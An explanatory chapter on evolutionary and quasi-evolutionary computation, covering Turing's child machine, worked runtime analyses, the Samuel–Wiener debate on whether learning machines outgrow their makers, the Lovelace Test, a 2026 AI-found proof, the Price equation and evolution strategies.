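# Evolutionary and Quasi-Evolutionary Methods for Building Machines That Outgrow Their Programmers

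## Turing's proposal and how artificial evolution works

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods that solve problems by trial and error, modeled on biological evolution. An engineer writes a procedure that generates candidate solutions, tests them, keeps the better ones and makes randomly altered copies of those to test in the next round. The candidates may be strings of numbers, neural networks or whole computer programs, and the best of them can do things that no one designed. Some related methods keep this cycle but replace the random changes with informed ones, made by an engineer or by a program that can write code.

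Alan Turing (1950), a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, described such a process when only a few electronic computers existed. His paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, is best known for the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Near the end, Turing estimated how much work it would take to program a machine to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he said he would be surprised if the machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty people working at his pace for fifty years would write roughly that many digits if they discarded nothing, so he thought a quicker method was desirable.

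Turing proposed instead to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

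Turing gave two reasons for expecting the process to run faster than natural evolution. First, survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to judge sooner. Second, the experimenter is not limited to random mutations. Someone who can trace a weakness to its cause "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it." This second reason departs from biology, where mutations do not arise because an organism needs them.

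Turing still wanted some randomness in the machine. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, such as 81. One can try each number in order from 51, or pick numbers at random. Searching in order avoids repeats but may mean crossing a huge stretch that contains no solutions. Random search repeats some numbers, but this matters little when many solutions exist, and Turing thought that many different behaviours would satisfy a teacher. He also argued that a machine's rules could change as it learned, and that its teacher would often not know what was going on inside it.

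Turing had made the connection to evolution even earlier, in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. It described a "genetical or evolutionary search" through combinations of genes, with survival value as the criterion. The computer scientist Langdon quotes the passage in a bibliography of genetic programming, the branch of the field that evolves computer programs. The report was first published in 1968, after Turing's death, and by then other people had begun work on artificial evolution without it. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, traces the field to numerous independent experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, which grew into several separate schools that merged only in the mid-1990s.

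### The parts of an evolutionary algorithm

The merged field has a fairly settled vocabulary. The *population* is the set of candidates that the procedure holds at one time. The *representation* is the form in which the computer stores and alters a candidate, such as a string of zeros and ones, a list of numbers or a program's source code. The *fitness measure*, or objective, is the score by which the procedure selects candidates, and the *evaluator* is the program or person that computes it. In Turing's scheme the experimenter was the evaluator.

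As Altenberg explains, "fitness" in population genetics means the number of offspring an organism can expect to have. In computing, it means the value of the objective. The difference matters because somebody has to choose an algorithm's fitness measure in advance, whereas an organism's fitness results from how it lives and reproduces.

*Variation* is any process that produces altered copies of a candidate. Its two classical forms are mutation, which makes a small random change such as turning a 0 into a 1, and crossover, which combines parts of two parents. *Selection* means keeping or copying some candidates more than others because of how they perform. *Inheritance* means passing a candidate's features to the versions made from it.

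With these parts in hand, the generic algorithm is short:

1. Generate a population of candidates, usually at random.
2. Run the evaluator on each candidate and record the score.
3. Select the candidates that will serve as parents, favouring high scores.
4. Make altered copies of the parents by mutation, crossover or both.
5. Replace some or all of the old population with the copies.
6. Stop if a candidate scores well enough or the time runs out. Otherwise return to step 2.

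Each step can be done in more than one way. For step 3, the textbook chapter *The Basics* lists several common rules. One draws parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. Another picks small groups at random and takes the best member of each. A third keeps only the top fraction of the population, which often brings quick progress but can leave a population of nearly identical candidates.

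The representation matters as much as the selection rule. Altenberg gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. If a program cuts two good tours in half and joins the pieces, the result will probably be invalid because it visits some cities twice and misses others. Programmers have to design special mutations that always yield a valid tour. Researchers in the field use the term *evolvability* for how readily changes to a representation yield useful new candidates.

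### A worked example

The smallest evolutionary algorithm has a population of one. For example, a program can start with a string of 100 bits, each set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, and try to reach a string of 100 ones. The fitness measure is the number of ones. On each trial, the program copies the string, flipping each bit of the copy with probability 1/100. If the copy has at least as many ones as the original, it replaces the original.

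There are 2^100 possible strings, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A program that guessed a billion of them at random every second would take about 40 trillion years on average to find the right one.

The evolutionary version finishes in about a thousand trials. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives a short argument for why it needs so few. Suppose s bits are still wrong. The chance that a trial flips a particular wrong bit and no other is 1/100 × (99/100)^99, or about 1 in 270. (For a string of n bits, it is about 1 in e·n, where e ≈ 2.718.) Such a copy has one more correct bit, so the program always keeps it. This can happen in s ways, so the expected wait for an improvement is at most about 270/s trials.

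A random string starts with about 50 wrong bits, so the first improvement takes five or six trials at most. The last takes about 270, because only one wrong bit is left. The waits add up to 270 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50), or roughly 1,220 trials. Such sums grow logarithmically, so the general formula for n bits has the leading term e·n·ln n, which is about 1,250 for n = 100.

Both figures are a little too high. The argument ignores trials that flip several bits and still improve the result, and the formula's leading term leaves out a correction. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) proved that the mean number of trials is e·n·ln n minus about 1.89n, plus much smaller terms. For 100 bits this gives about 1,070 trials.

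Selection depends on inheritance. If the program flipped each bit with probability 1/2 instead of 1/100, every copy would be a random string unrelated to its parent. The same selection rule would then be no better than random guessing, because nothing gained on one trial would carry over to the next.

The result also depends on the fitness measure. If the string, the mutation and the selection rule stay the same, but the evaluator gives 1 point to the perfect string and 0 to every other, a string with 99 ones scores the same as a string with none. Researchers call this the needle-in-a-haystack problem. Every copy ties with its parent and replaces it, so the string wanders at random until it happens to land on the goal. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) explains that since all the other points have the same fitness, testing them yields no information about where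 the needle is.

In *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, Doerr and Kelley (2023) derived the exact expected time for this case, extending a result from 1999. It is close to 2^n/(1 − 1/e), which for 100 bits is about 2 × 10^30 trials, or about 1.6 times as many as blind guessing needs. The program needs more trials because in about 37 percent of them no bit flips, so it tests the same string again.

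Between these extremes, the number of trials depends on how much credit the score gives for partial success. If the score counts only the 1s before the first 0, the program has to correct the bits from left to right, which takes about 8,600 trials according to a formula that Doerr and Kelley report. Another measure divides the string into blocks and gives a point for each block made up entirely of 1s. The number of trials then grows exponentially with block length, because the program gets no credit for a partly correct block. For ten-bit blocks, the search takes tens of thousands of trials, still far fewer than 10^30.

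A score can also lead the search away from the best string. Hwang and colleagues mention that earlier researchers constructed functions on which this algorithm needs on the order of n^n trials. For 100 bits that is about 10^200 trials, far more than listing every string would take.

So mutation and selection are not effective search methods for every problem. Altenberg cites the 1995 "No Free Lunch" theorems, according to which all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all problems. An evolutionary algorithm beats guessing only where small changes to a good candidate tend to produce other good candidates and the score reflects any improvement.

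Turing had noticed a related limit in teaching. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, he reasoned, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child learning a poem this way would have to guess each word, and would be hit many times before learning the whole text. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language as well.

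The example also shows a practical weakness in Turing's proposal. A computer can count the ones in a string almost instantly, but Turing assumed that educating each child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. Even at one year per machine, a thousand trials would take a thousand years. An experimenter with good ideas about what to change might need far fewer trials, but large-scale evolution needs a fast, inexpensive evaluator, which in practice is nearly always a program.

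### Neural networks, gradient descent and language models

A *neural network*, a later technology that comes up throughout this subject, is a mathematical function built from many simple connected units. Each connection has a number called a weight, and the weights determine the network's output for each input. The designer chooses the layout, and a training process sets the weights.

The usual training process is *gradient descent*. The program measures how wrong the network's outputs are, calculates which combined change to the weights would reduce the error fastest, and adjusts them all slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times, often over very many examples.

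A *language model* is a neural network trained by gradient descent on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It can write new text, including computer code, by predicting one fragment after another.

Gradient descent gets much more information from each test than evolution does. An evolutionary algorithm gets a single score for each candidate, while the gradient shows which way to adjust every weight. The textbook chapter *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* compares the two on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Gradient descent reached 98.9 percent accuracy on digits not used in training. A simple evolutionary algorithm with a population of 101 reached 82.4 percent after 300 rounds, and the best of the more refined evolutionary methods reached 98.1 percent. These are single runs, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between the simple algorithm and gradient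 descent is large.

Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change, and many goals don't provide one. A program either passes a test or fails it, and a robot may fall over because of something it did many steps earlier. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score at the end. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* also describes a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross random terrain, where success means an average of 300 points over 100 attempts. A standard gradient-based method averaged 240 to 250. Evolution passed 300, but only when each candidate's score was its average over 16 attempts. When candidates were scored on a single attempt, they could win by being given easy terrain, and the best one averaged only 220 to 230.

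## What it means for a machine to outgrow its programmer

A programmer who evolves a walking robot supplies ways to score and alter candidates, but writes no rules for walking. Whether the robot has outgrown the programmer depends on the sense of "outgrow", and people use at least three. A machine can *outperform* its maker at a task. It can *surprise* its maker by doing things the maker neither specified nor foresaw. It can also be *opaque* to its maker, who cannot explain how it works.

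Each of these can happen without the other two. A pocket calculator outperforms its designer at arithmetic, but the designer chose its method of multiplication and can explain each step from the circuit diagram. The designer may not know a particular ten-digit product in advance, but does know the rule every answer will follow.

A random-number generator can surprise its builder, but it does not outperform them. An engineer who builds one that counts the clicks of a radioactive source cannot foresee the next number, but can explain the device completely and could get equally random numbers by throwing dice. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing described computers with a random element of this kind. He noted that some people said such a machine had free will, though he would not use the phrase himself.

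As an example of opacity alone, suppose an engineer trains a neural network by gradient descent to copy the engineer's own checkers moves from a record of past games. The copy is imperfect, so the network plays in the engineer's style but slightly worse. It never beats the engineer or plays anything new, yet the engineer cannot say how its thousands of weights produce a move.

Opacity here means that a machine's maker does not understand how it works. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study the outputs and predict the next one. The program was opaque to outsiders but not to Turing, who had written it and knew how it worked.

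Surprising behavior proves little by itself, since faulty machines also surprise their makers. A more interesting case is a machine that does something well using methods nobody gave it. The long dispute over whether machines can originate anything is mostly about such cases.

### Lovelace's objection

The classic argument that machines cannot outgrow their programmers comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In the 1840s she wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She said it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

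Her sentence can mean that a machine only carries out instructions that people have given it, which is true of every digital computer. It can also mean that a machine can show no skill that people did not already have and know how to describe. The second claim is much stronger and does not follow from the first. A programmer may know how to program a machine to search, or to adjust itself after a loss, without knowing what it will find or how well it will play afterward.

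The physicist Douglas Hartree remarked in 1949 that Lovelace's statement did not rule out equipment that would "think for itself". Turing agreed, and took her to mean only that the evidence available to her gave no reason to credit the Analytical Engine with originality. He added an argument that probably had not occurred to her or to Babbage. The Engine was a universal machine, which means that with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have done so too, given a suitable program.

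Turing also considered the objection that a machine can never take people by surprise. He first answered that machines often surprised him, mainly because he calculated in a hurry and made careless assumptions. This answer is weak, because a programmer's carelessness is not evidence in the machine's favour. Turing expected critics to reply that the surprise came from his own creative mental act and reflected no credit on the machine. He pointed out that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine.

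His better answer is that people, especially mathematicians and philosophers, wrongly assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If this were true, everyone who had learned the rules of checkers would know the best move in every position. But working out consequences takes effort, and a machine can do work that its programmer has not done.

### Samuel's checkers program

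Within ten years, people had a real program to argue about, because Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written one that learned to play checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described how the program chose and improved its moves.

To choose a move, the program looked several moves ahead and built a tree of possible moves and replies. It scored each position at the end of the tree with a weighted sum of board features. It then worked backward through the tree, assuming that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest.

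Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn. One was rote learning, in which the program saved positions along with the scores it had computed for them. When a saved position came up again at the edge of a search, its stored score already reflected several further moves, so the program in effect searched further ahead. With about 53,000 positions saved, it played like a better-than-average novice and was best in openings and endings.

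Samuel's program also tended to drift, because a quick win and a slow win had the same score. Samuel gave it what he called a sense of direction by slightly reducing the magnitude of a position's score for each move needed to reach it. The program then chose quicker wins and slower losses.

The other method, which Samuel called generalization, changed the weights in the score. Two versions of the program played each other. Version A adjusted its weights after each move, while version B kept the same weights for the whole game. If A won, B received A's weights. Otherwise, the program made an arbitrary change to A's weights and tried again. The resulting program played the middle game well, but its openings and endings stayed weak, and good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable."

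The program lost to Samuel at first and eventually beat him. But Samuel was not a champion, and stronger players could still beat the program, so a machine can outperform its maker without being among the best at the task.

### The dispute in *Science*

Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He thought some machines already "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which makes them useful but potentially dangerous.

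Wiener's main example was checkers. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a learning program could be clearly better than the person who had programmed it. People who had played against such programs reported original tactics, some quite unforeseen. Wiener saw originality even in the weights the programs learned, although the list of features was fixed.

His argument runs as follows:

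1. A learning machine can beat its programmer, using tactics that the programmer did not foresee.
2. People may be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task.
3. To prevent a harmful result, people must understand what the machine is doing while they can still intervene.
4. Therefore, having built a machine does not guarantee effective control over it.

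Samuel replied in *Science* four months later, on September 16, 1960. The central passages, which Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints, contain an argument of their own:

1. Apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in."
2. Any intention that a machine seems to have is the programmer's, or follows from the programmer's intentions by rules that the programmer specified.
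3. A machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
4. Anyone who disagrees must believe in magic, or else believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.
5. Therefore, a machine has no will of its own.

Samuel's claims about intentions are compatible with Wiener's claims about checkers because they address different questions. Wiener was talking about machines that outperform and surprise their programmers, and that stay opaque for long enough to matter. Samuel was talking about where a machine's goals come from. His program beat him even though he had made winning its goal and had written the rules by which it changed its weights.

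They do disagree about whether anything comes out of a machine that people did not put in. Samuel's statement is true if "put in" covers every consequence of the program and its inputs. But then it places no limit on what a machine can do, and Samuel could not have used it to predict his own defeats. If "put in" covers only what the programmer knew, Samuel's own program is a counterexample, because it beat him with weights he did not know.

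Wiener's reasoning also has a gap. He concluded from the checkers results that the programs escape the "completely effective control" of their makers, but a player who loses at checkers can still switch off the computer. Wiener needed his further premise about speed to get from surprise to loss of control, and checkers does not illustrate that premise because people have time to consider each move. Still, Samuel's point about borrowed goals does not remove the danger. Wiener compared machines to the magic in folk tales that grants wishes too literally, and people supply the goal in those tales too.

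The checkers programs gave each man some support. Wiener noted that they were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because their designers had them use the same strategy at every stage of the game. The designers' choices still limited what the machine could learn.

Samuel's last premise is the weakest. He treated the idea that people are mechanical as obviously unacceptable, but Turing had already taken it seriously. Turing compared the search for the mind to peeling an onion, where each function found to be mechanical is a skin to strip off, and perhaps nothing remains at the center. He also asked how anyone can be sure that their original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher. If work that follows from earlier inputs by fixed rules cannot be original, and people work that way too, then Samuel's argument also rules out human originality.

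Samuel kept his view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man." He later drafted comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener concluded that machines were dangerous only as embodiments of human stupidity, not as beings with an independent will. Samuel (1981) judged this still valid and called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession."

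In the same comments, Samuel predicted that computers would take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. He evidently expected machines to outperform people, but he denied that they had wills of their own or that anyone should blame them for human failings.

### Turing's learning machine and Lucas's reply

Samuel's program makes it easier to see a puzzle that Turing had raised about learning machines. A machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, so they cannot change. Yet a machine that learns seems to change its rules.

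Turing answered in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the complete rules stay the same, and that the rules that change are more modest and hold only for a time. In the checkers program, the instructions for searching, scoring and adjusting weights stayed the same from the first game to the last. The weights changed, and so did the program's ranking of positions. Turing suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, perhaps because lawmakers pass and repeal ordinary laws within its lasting framework.

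Lovelace's remark therefore fits the fixed instructions, which a person did write, better than it fits the weights. Turing also thought her remark made ordinary programming sound easier than it is. Programmers must struggle to keep a clear picture of what the machine is doing at each moment. He observed that most of the programs a person could put into a computer would make it do something that looks senseless or random. In his view, intelligent behaviour departs slightly from disciplined calculation, but not so far that it becomes random or falls into pointless loops.

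Turing also offered an analogy for a machine that would go well beyond what its maker gave it. Someone can put an idea into a machine and get a response that soon dies away, like the sound of a struck piano string. Similarly, a neutron entering a nuclear reactor below a certain size sets off a disturbance that fades, but above that size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are "supercritical", and one idea may lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

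A small improvement near the threshold can make a very large difference to the number of ideas that follow from one. Let m be the average number of new ideas that each idea produces. One injected idea then leads to 1 + m + m² + m³ + … ideas, including itself. If m is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − m), which gives 2 ideas when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

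The arithmetic does not show that any machine can reach the threshold, and it does not measure whether the ideas are any good. Turing called the analogy a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, replied in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Lucas is best known for arguing from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that the human mind is not a machine. He was willing to suppose, with Turing, that something new might appear above a certain level of complexity. Such a machine might do intelligent things that were neither programmed into it nor mistakes nor random. But Lucas argued that it would then no longer count as a machine for the purposes of the debate, however it had been built.

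Lucas had a reason for this, though it can look like winning by definition. His opponents held that the mind works on mechanical principles, so that one can understand the whole from the operation of its parts. A device that nobody can understand in this way would not support their claim, even if it were manufactured.

His reply still confuses surprise with the absence of mechanism. The checkers program made good moves that its maker had not foreseen, and all of them followed from its instructions and stored numbers. Lucas could answer that he meant a different kind of surprise, but he would then have to say what kind and why no arrangement of parts could produce it.

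Under this reply, engineers might still build something that exceeds what they put into it, and the only dispute is over what to call the result. Turing wanted the word "machine" to include such a thing. When he set the terms of the imitation game, he wanted to allow for engineers who build a machine that works but cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because their method was largely experimental.

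### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's demand for originality into a test. They published it in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), and they meant it as a replacement for Turing's imitation game, which they thought a program could win by trickery. A program passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

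1. It produces some output, such as a story or a proof.
2. The output is not a hardware fluke, but comes from a process that the program can repeat.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced the output by appealing to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

Despite its name, this test measures opacity more than surprise. Samuel's program fails it because Samuel could in principle have printed the weights and the search tree and shown why any move, however unexpected, scored highest. The radioactive random-number generator also fails, because its designer can explain exactly why the numbers are unpredictable.

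One objection is that the result depends on how much time the designer has, so the same program could pass with a deadline of one month and fail with a deadline of one lifetime. Every step of a digital computer's work follows from its program, inputs and stored data, so a designer with unlimited time and full records could trace any output back to its causes, and no program would pass. A designer with only an afternoon might fail to explain quite ordinary software. A modern processor gets through a billion steps in about a second, and a person who checked one step per second without rest would need about 32 years to follow them.

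A step-by-step trace may not explain much. Someone who has followed a billion additions may still not know why the program wrote one story rather than another. The test is nearly impossible to pass if a trace counts as an explanation. If the designer must instead give a short account that a person can understand, the result depends on what people find illuminating.

The test is more useful if the examiner sets a deadline and defines what counts as an explanation. Opacity then depends on the machine, the particular people trying to explain it, and the time they have. It can end when those people learn more, even if the machine has not changed.

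### A mathematical proof from 2026

A recent result in mathematics shows how much the three senses can differ in one system. An internal version of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, found a solution to the invariant subspace problem, and Anthropic published it in December 2026.

The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that turn vectors into other vectors and respect addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has at least one nonzero vector that it only rescales. The line through that vector is an *invariant subspace*, meaning that the operator sends every point in it to a point in it. An operator is bounded if it never stretches vectors by more than some fixed factor. The open question was whether every bounded operator on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, has a closed invariant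 subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space.

Specialists had worked on the invariant subspace problem for decades. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that the answer is yes for compact operators, an important class. Lomonosov extended their result in 1973. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that the answer is no in the more general setting of Banach spaces. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof of a positive answer for Hilbert space in 2013, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. Enflo's *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces* (2023) also argues for a positive answer.

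Claude's five-page paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator, on the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum, that has no invariant subspace of the required kind. The operator is the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, each extending an operator on a larger finite-dimensional space than the last. The proof then assumes that such an invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction.

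Claude built on earlier work. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that on November 5 it read a construction from an October result by OpenAI, another AI company. That result solved an easier problem about subspaces that remain invariant under every operator commuting with the given one (two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result). OpenAI's construction kept its blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. But if a projection P commutes with an operator T, then T(Px) = P(Tx), so T maps the range of P into itself. Any such projection other than zero and the identity therefore yields an invariant subspace, which a full counterexample must avoid. Claude instead joined copies of the same block through small perturbations, and it had the proof on November 14.

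The model outperformed both its makers and the specialists on this problem, which leading experts had failed to solve for decades. Proving one theorem does not show that it is a better mathematician in general.

The result also goes beyond what anyone specified. A proof was a foreseeable kind of output, but nobody gave the model this one, and specialists had disagreed even about the answer. In Turing's terms, the model took someone else's idea and produced a stronger result, though one success is not enough to estimate how many ideas each idea produces on average.

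Every human proof follows from its axioms, so we cannot deny that the model found something new just because its proof does too. Samuel could say that the result merely follows from what people put in, and in one respect he would be right, because each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. The version written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, rests on only three standard axioms.

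The proof is not opaque, though whether its discovery is opaque is a separate question. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, then worked with the model to improve the presentation. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, independently rebuilt the Lean version and ran it through three proof checkers, all of which accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert space, not merely a Banach space. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of the construction.

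The discovery is harder to explain. Its dates and its use of OpenAI's construction are known, but they do not explain how the network's weights turned that construction into the new one. Checking every line of the proof would not reveal this either. The Lovelace Test depends on how a program produced its output, so even a complete understanding of the theorem would not settle whether Claude passes.

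## What makes a method evolutionary or quasi-evolutionary

Biologists' test for evolution is stricter than requiring each version to build on an earlier one. Turing's experimenter, Samuel's checkers program and the training of a language model all meet that condition, but so does sculpting, where each cut starts from the result of the last.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

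1. Individuals in a population differ in form, function or behavior.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Fitness is heritable, so parents that leave many descendants tend to have offspring that do the same.

A population evolves while all three hold. They correspond to variation, selection and inheritance in an evolutionary algorithm.

Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open. It can be genetic or cultural, and by the same reasoning it can be the copying of a file. He also did not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster.

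The individuals don't have to be alive. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed RNA with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced a mutant that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, if both started in equal amounts, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one after 40 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on its surroundings.

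Philosophers still disagree about the third condition, heredity. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) found variation, heredity and fitness differences at the core of most summaries of what such evolution requires, but *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* (2022) argues that selection does not require heredity. The dispute is partly about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that some authors use the term for one contributor to Darwin's process and others use it for the whole cycle. A program that scores a thousand random networks and keeps the best has performed selection, but nothing evolves until the program also makes altered copies of that network and tests them.

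### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions give a yes or no answer, but many methods combine selection with deliberate improvement. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two:

Δz̄ = cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a candidate's score (or any other trait), w is the number of copies it leaves, and Δz is the copies' average score minus the parent's. A bar or an E means an average over the parents. The covariance, cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when high scorers leave more copies.

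Suppose three parents score 2, 4 and 6 and leave 0, 1 and 2 copies respectively. The table compares exact copying, blind copying that loses 0.5 points on average, and guided copying that gains 1.

| Parent's score | Number of copies | Exact copies | Blind copies | Guided copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none | none | none |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 6, 6 | 5.5, 5.5 | 7, 7 |
| Average: 4 | Average: 1 | Average: 5.33 | Average: 4.83 | Average: 6.33 |

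The average of w × z is (0 + 4 + 12)/3, or 5.33, and the product of the averages is 4, so selection adds 1.33. With blind copying, the copying term is −0.5 and the population gains 0.83. With guided copying, the term is +1 and the population gains 2.33. Selection accounts for a little over half of that larger gain.

The equation also quantifies how much selection depends on inheritance. If the copies bore no relation to their parents and averaged 4 whichever parents were copied, the copying term would be −1.33 and exactly cancel the gain from selection.

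*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) labels the two parts of improvement "natural selection" and "environmental change". In computing, "environmental change" has to cover everything that happens to a candidate between parent and copy, including an engineer's repairs. The more of the improvement that comes from this part, the further a method is from pure evolution. A method is quasi-evolutionary if it keeps what works over many rounds but either guides the changes or has no competing population.

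The sign of the copying term is an imperfect guide, though. In the 100-bit string from the worked example, each bit of a copy flips with probability 1/100. If the parent has 90 ones, a copy loses 0.8 ones on average. If the parent has only 30, a copy gains 0.4 on average. The mutation is equally blind in both cases, but a random change is more likely to improve a bad candidate.

A fairer measure of guidance compares the copying term with what blind changes to the same parents would give. In the table, guidance adds 1.5 points, the difference between +1 and −0.5. This average can still hide rare successes. A language model that rewrites programs might break most of them and still be useful, because selection can keep the few it greatly improves.

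Whether a method is evolutionary also depends on what counts as a candidate. If we count only the string that survives each trial, the 100-bit program has a population of one and we see no selection. If we also count the mutated copy that the program tests, there are two candidates and one survives. It is more sensible to count everything the evaluator scores, because otherwise the record omits the rejected mutations.

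### Evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies* are a family of methods that Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in Germany in the 1960s and 1970s. The version now in use on neural networks keeps one current network and tests a cloud of slightly altered copies around it. Call the network's list of weights θ. Each round has four steps:

1. For each copy, draw a list ε of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, one number per weight.
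2. Add σε to the weights, where σ is a small number that sets the size of the changes.
3. Run each altered network and record its score F(θ + σε).
4. Move θ toward the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

The last step rests on an identity:

∇E[F(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

The left side is the gradient of the cloud's average score, the direction in which moving θ raises that average fastest. The right side can be computed from just the scores and the random numbers that produced them. The identity holds because moving θ changes the probability of landing on each altered network. Differentiating the bell curve that gives those probabilities produces the factor ε/σ, so there is no need to differentiate F.

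For example, suppose there is only one weight, θ, and F = −(θ − 5)², which is highest at θ = 5. Let θ = 3 and σ = 0.1. Trying ε = 1 gives a score of −3.61, and ε = −1 gives −4.41. Multiplying each score by its ε, averaging and dividing by σ gives (−3.61 + 4.41)/0.2 = 4, which equals the true slope at θ = 3.

The method also works on pass-or-fail scores. Suppose a network passes when θ exceeds 5 and fails otherwise. At θ = 4 the slope of the score is zero, so gradient descent can't improve θ. But with σ = 1, about 16 percent of the altered copies pass, and that share rises as θ does. The slope of the average score is about 0.24, which evolution strategies can use to increase θ.

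This is a form of selection, even though no candidate survives as an individual. Because the change ε averages zero, E[Fε] equals the covariance between the score F and ε. Apart from a scaling factor, this covariance is the selection term in Price's equation, with each weight as the trait. The next center is a blend of all the candidates, in which the better ones count for more.

As σ shrinks, the cloud's average score approaches the score of the network at its center, and the update approaches the ordinary gradient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) derives how small σ must be in a large network. A random change of size σ to each of d weights moves the network a total distance of about σ√d. With a billion weights and σ = 0.001, that is about 32. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow, the update converges to the gradient, provided the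 score is smooth near the current weights and does not grow too quickly elsewhere. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even on some smooth functions.

### When mutation follows the gradient

A simpler procedure also approximates gradient descent, without a cloud. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a single network whose weights all receive small random changes at once. The program computes the *loss* U, a measure of error, before and after each such mutation. It always accepts a mutation that does not raise the loss, and accepts one that raises it by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection. Otherwise it restores the old weights.

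For very small mutations, they proved, the weights x change over time t as

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U + random noise

The noise cancels when averaged over many independent runs, so the mutated network follows the same path as gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the program rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average path still runs straight downhill, but the speed no longer depends on the steepness of the slope.

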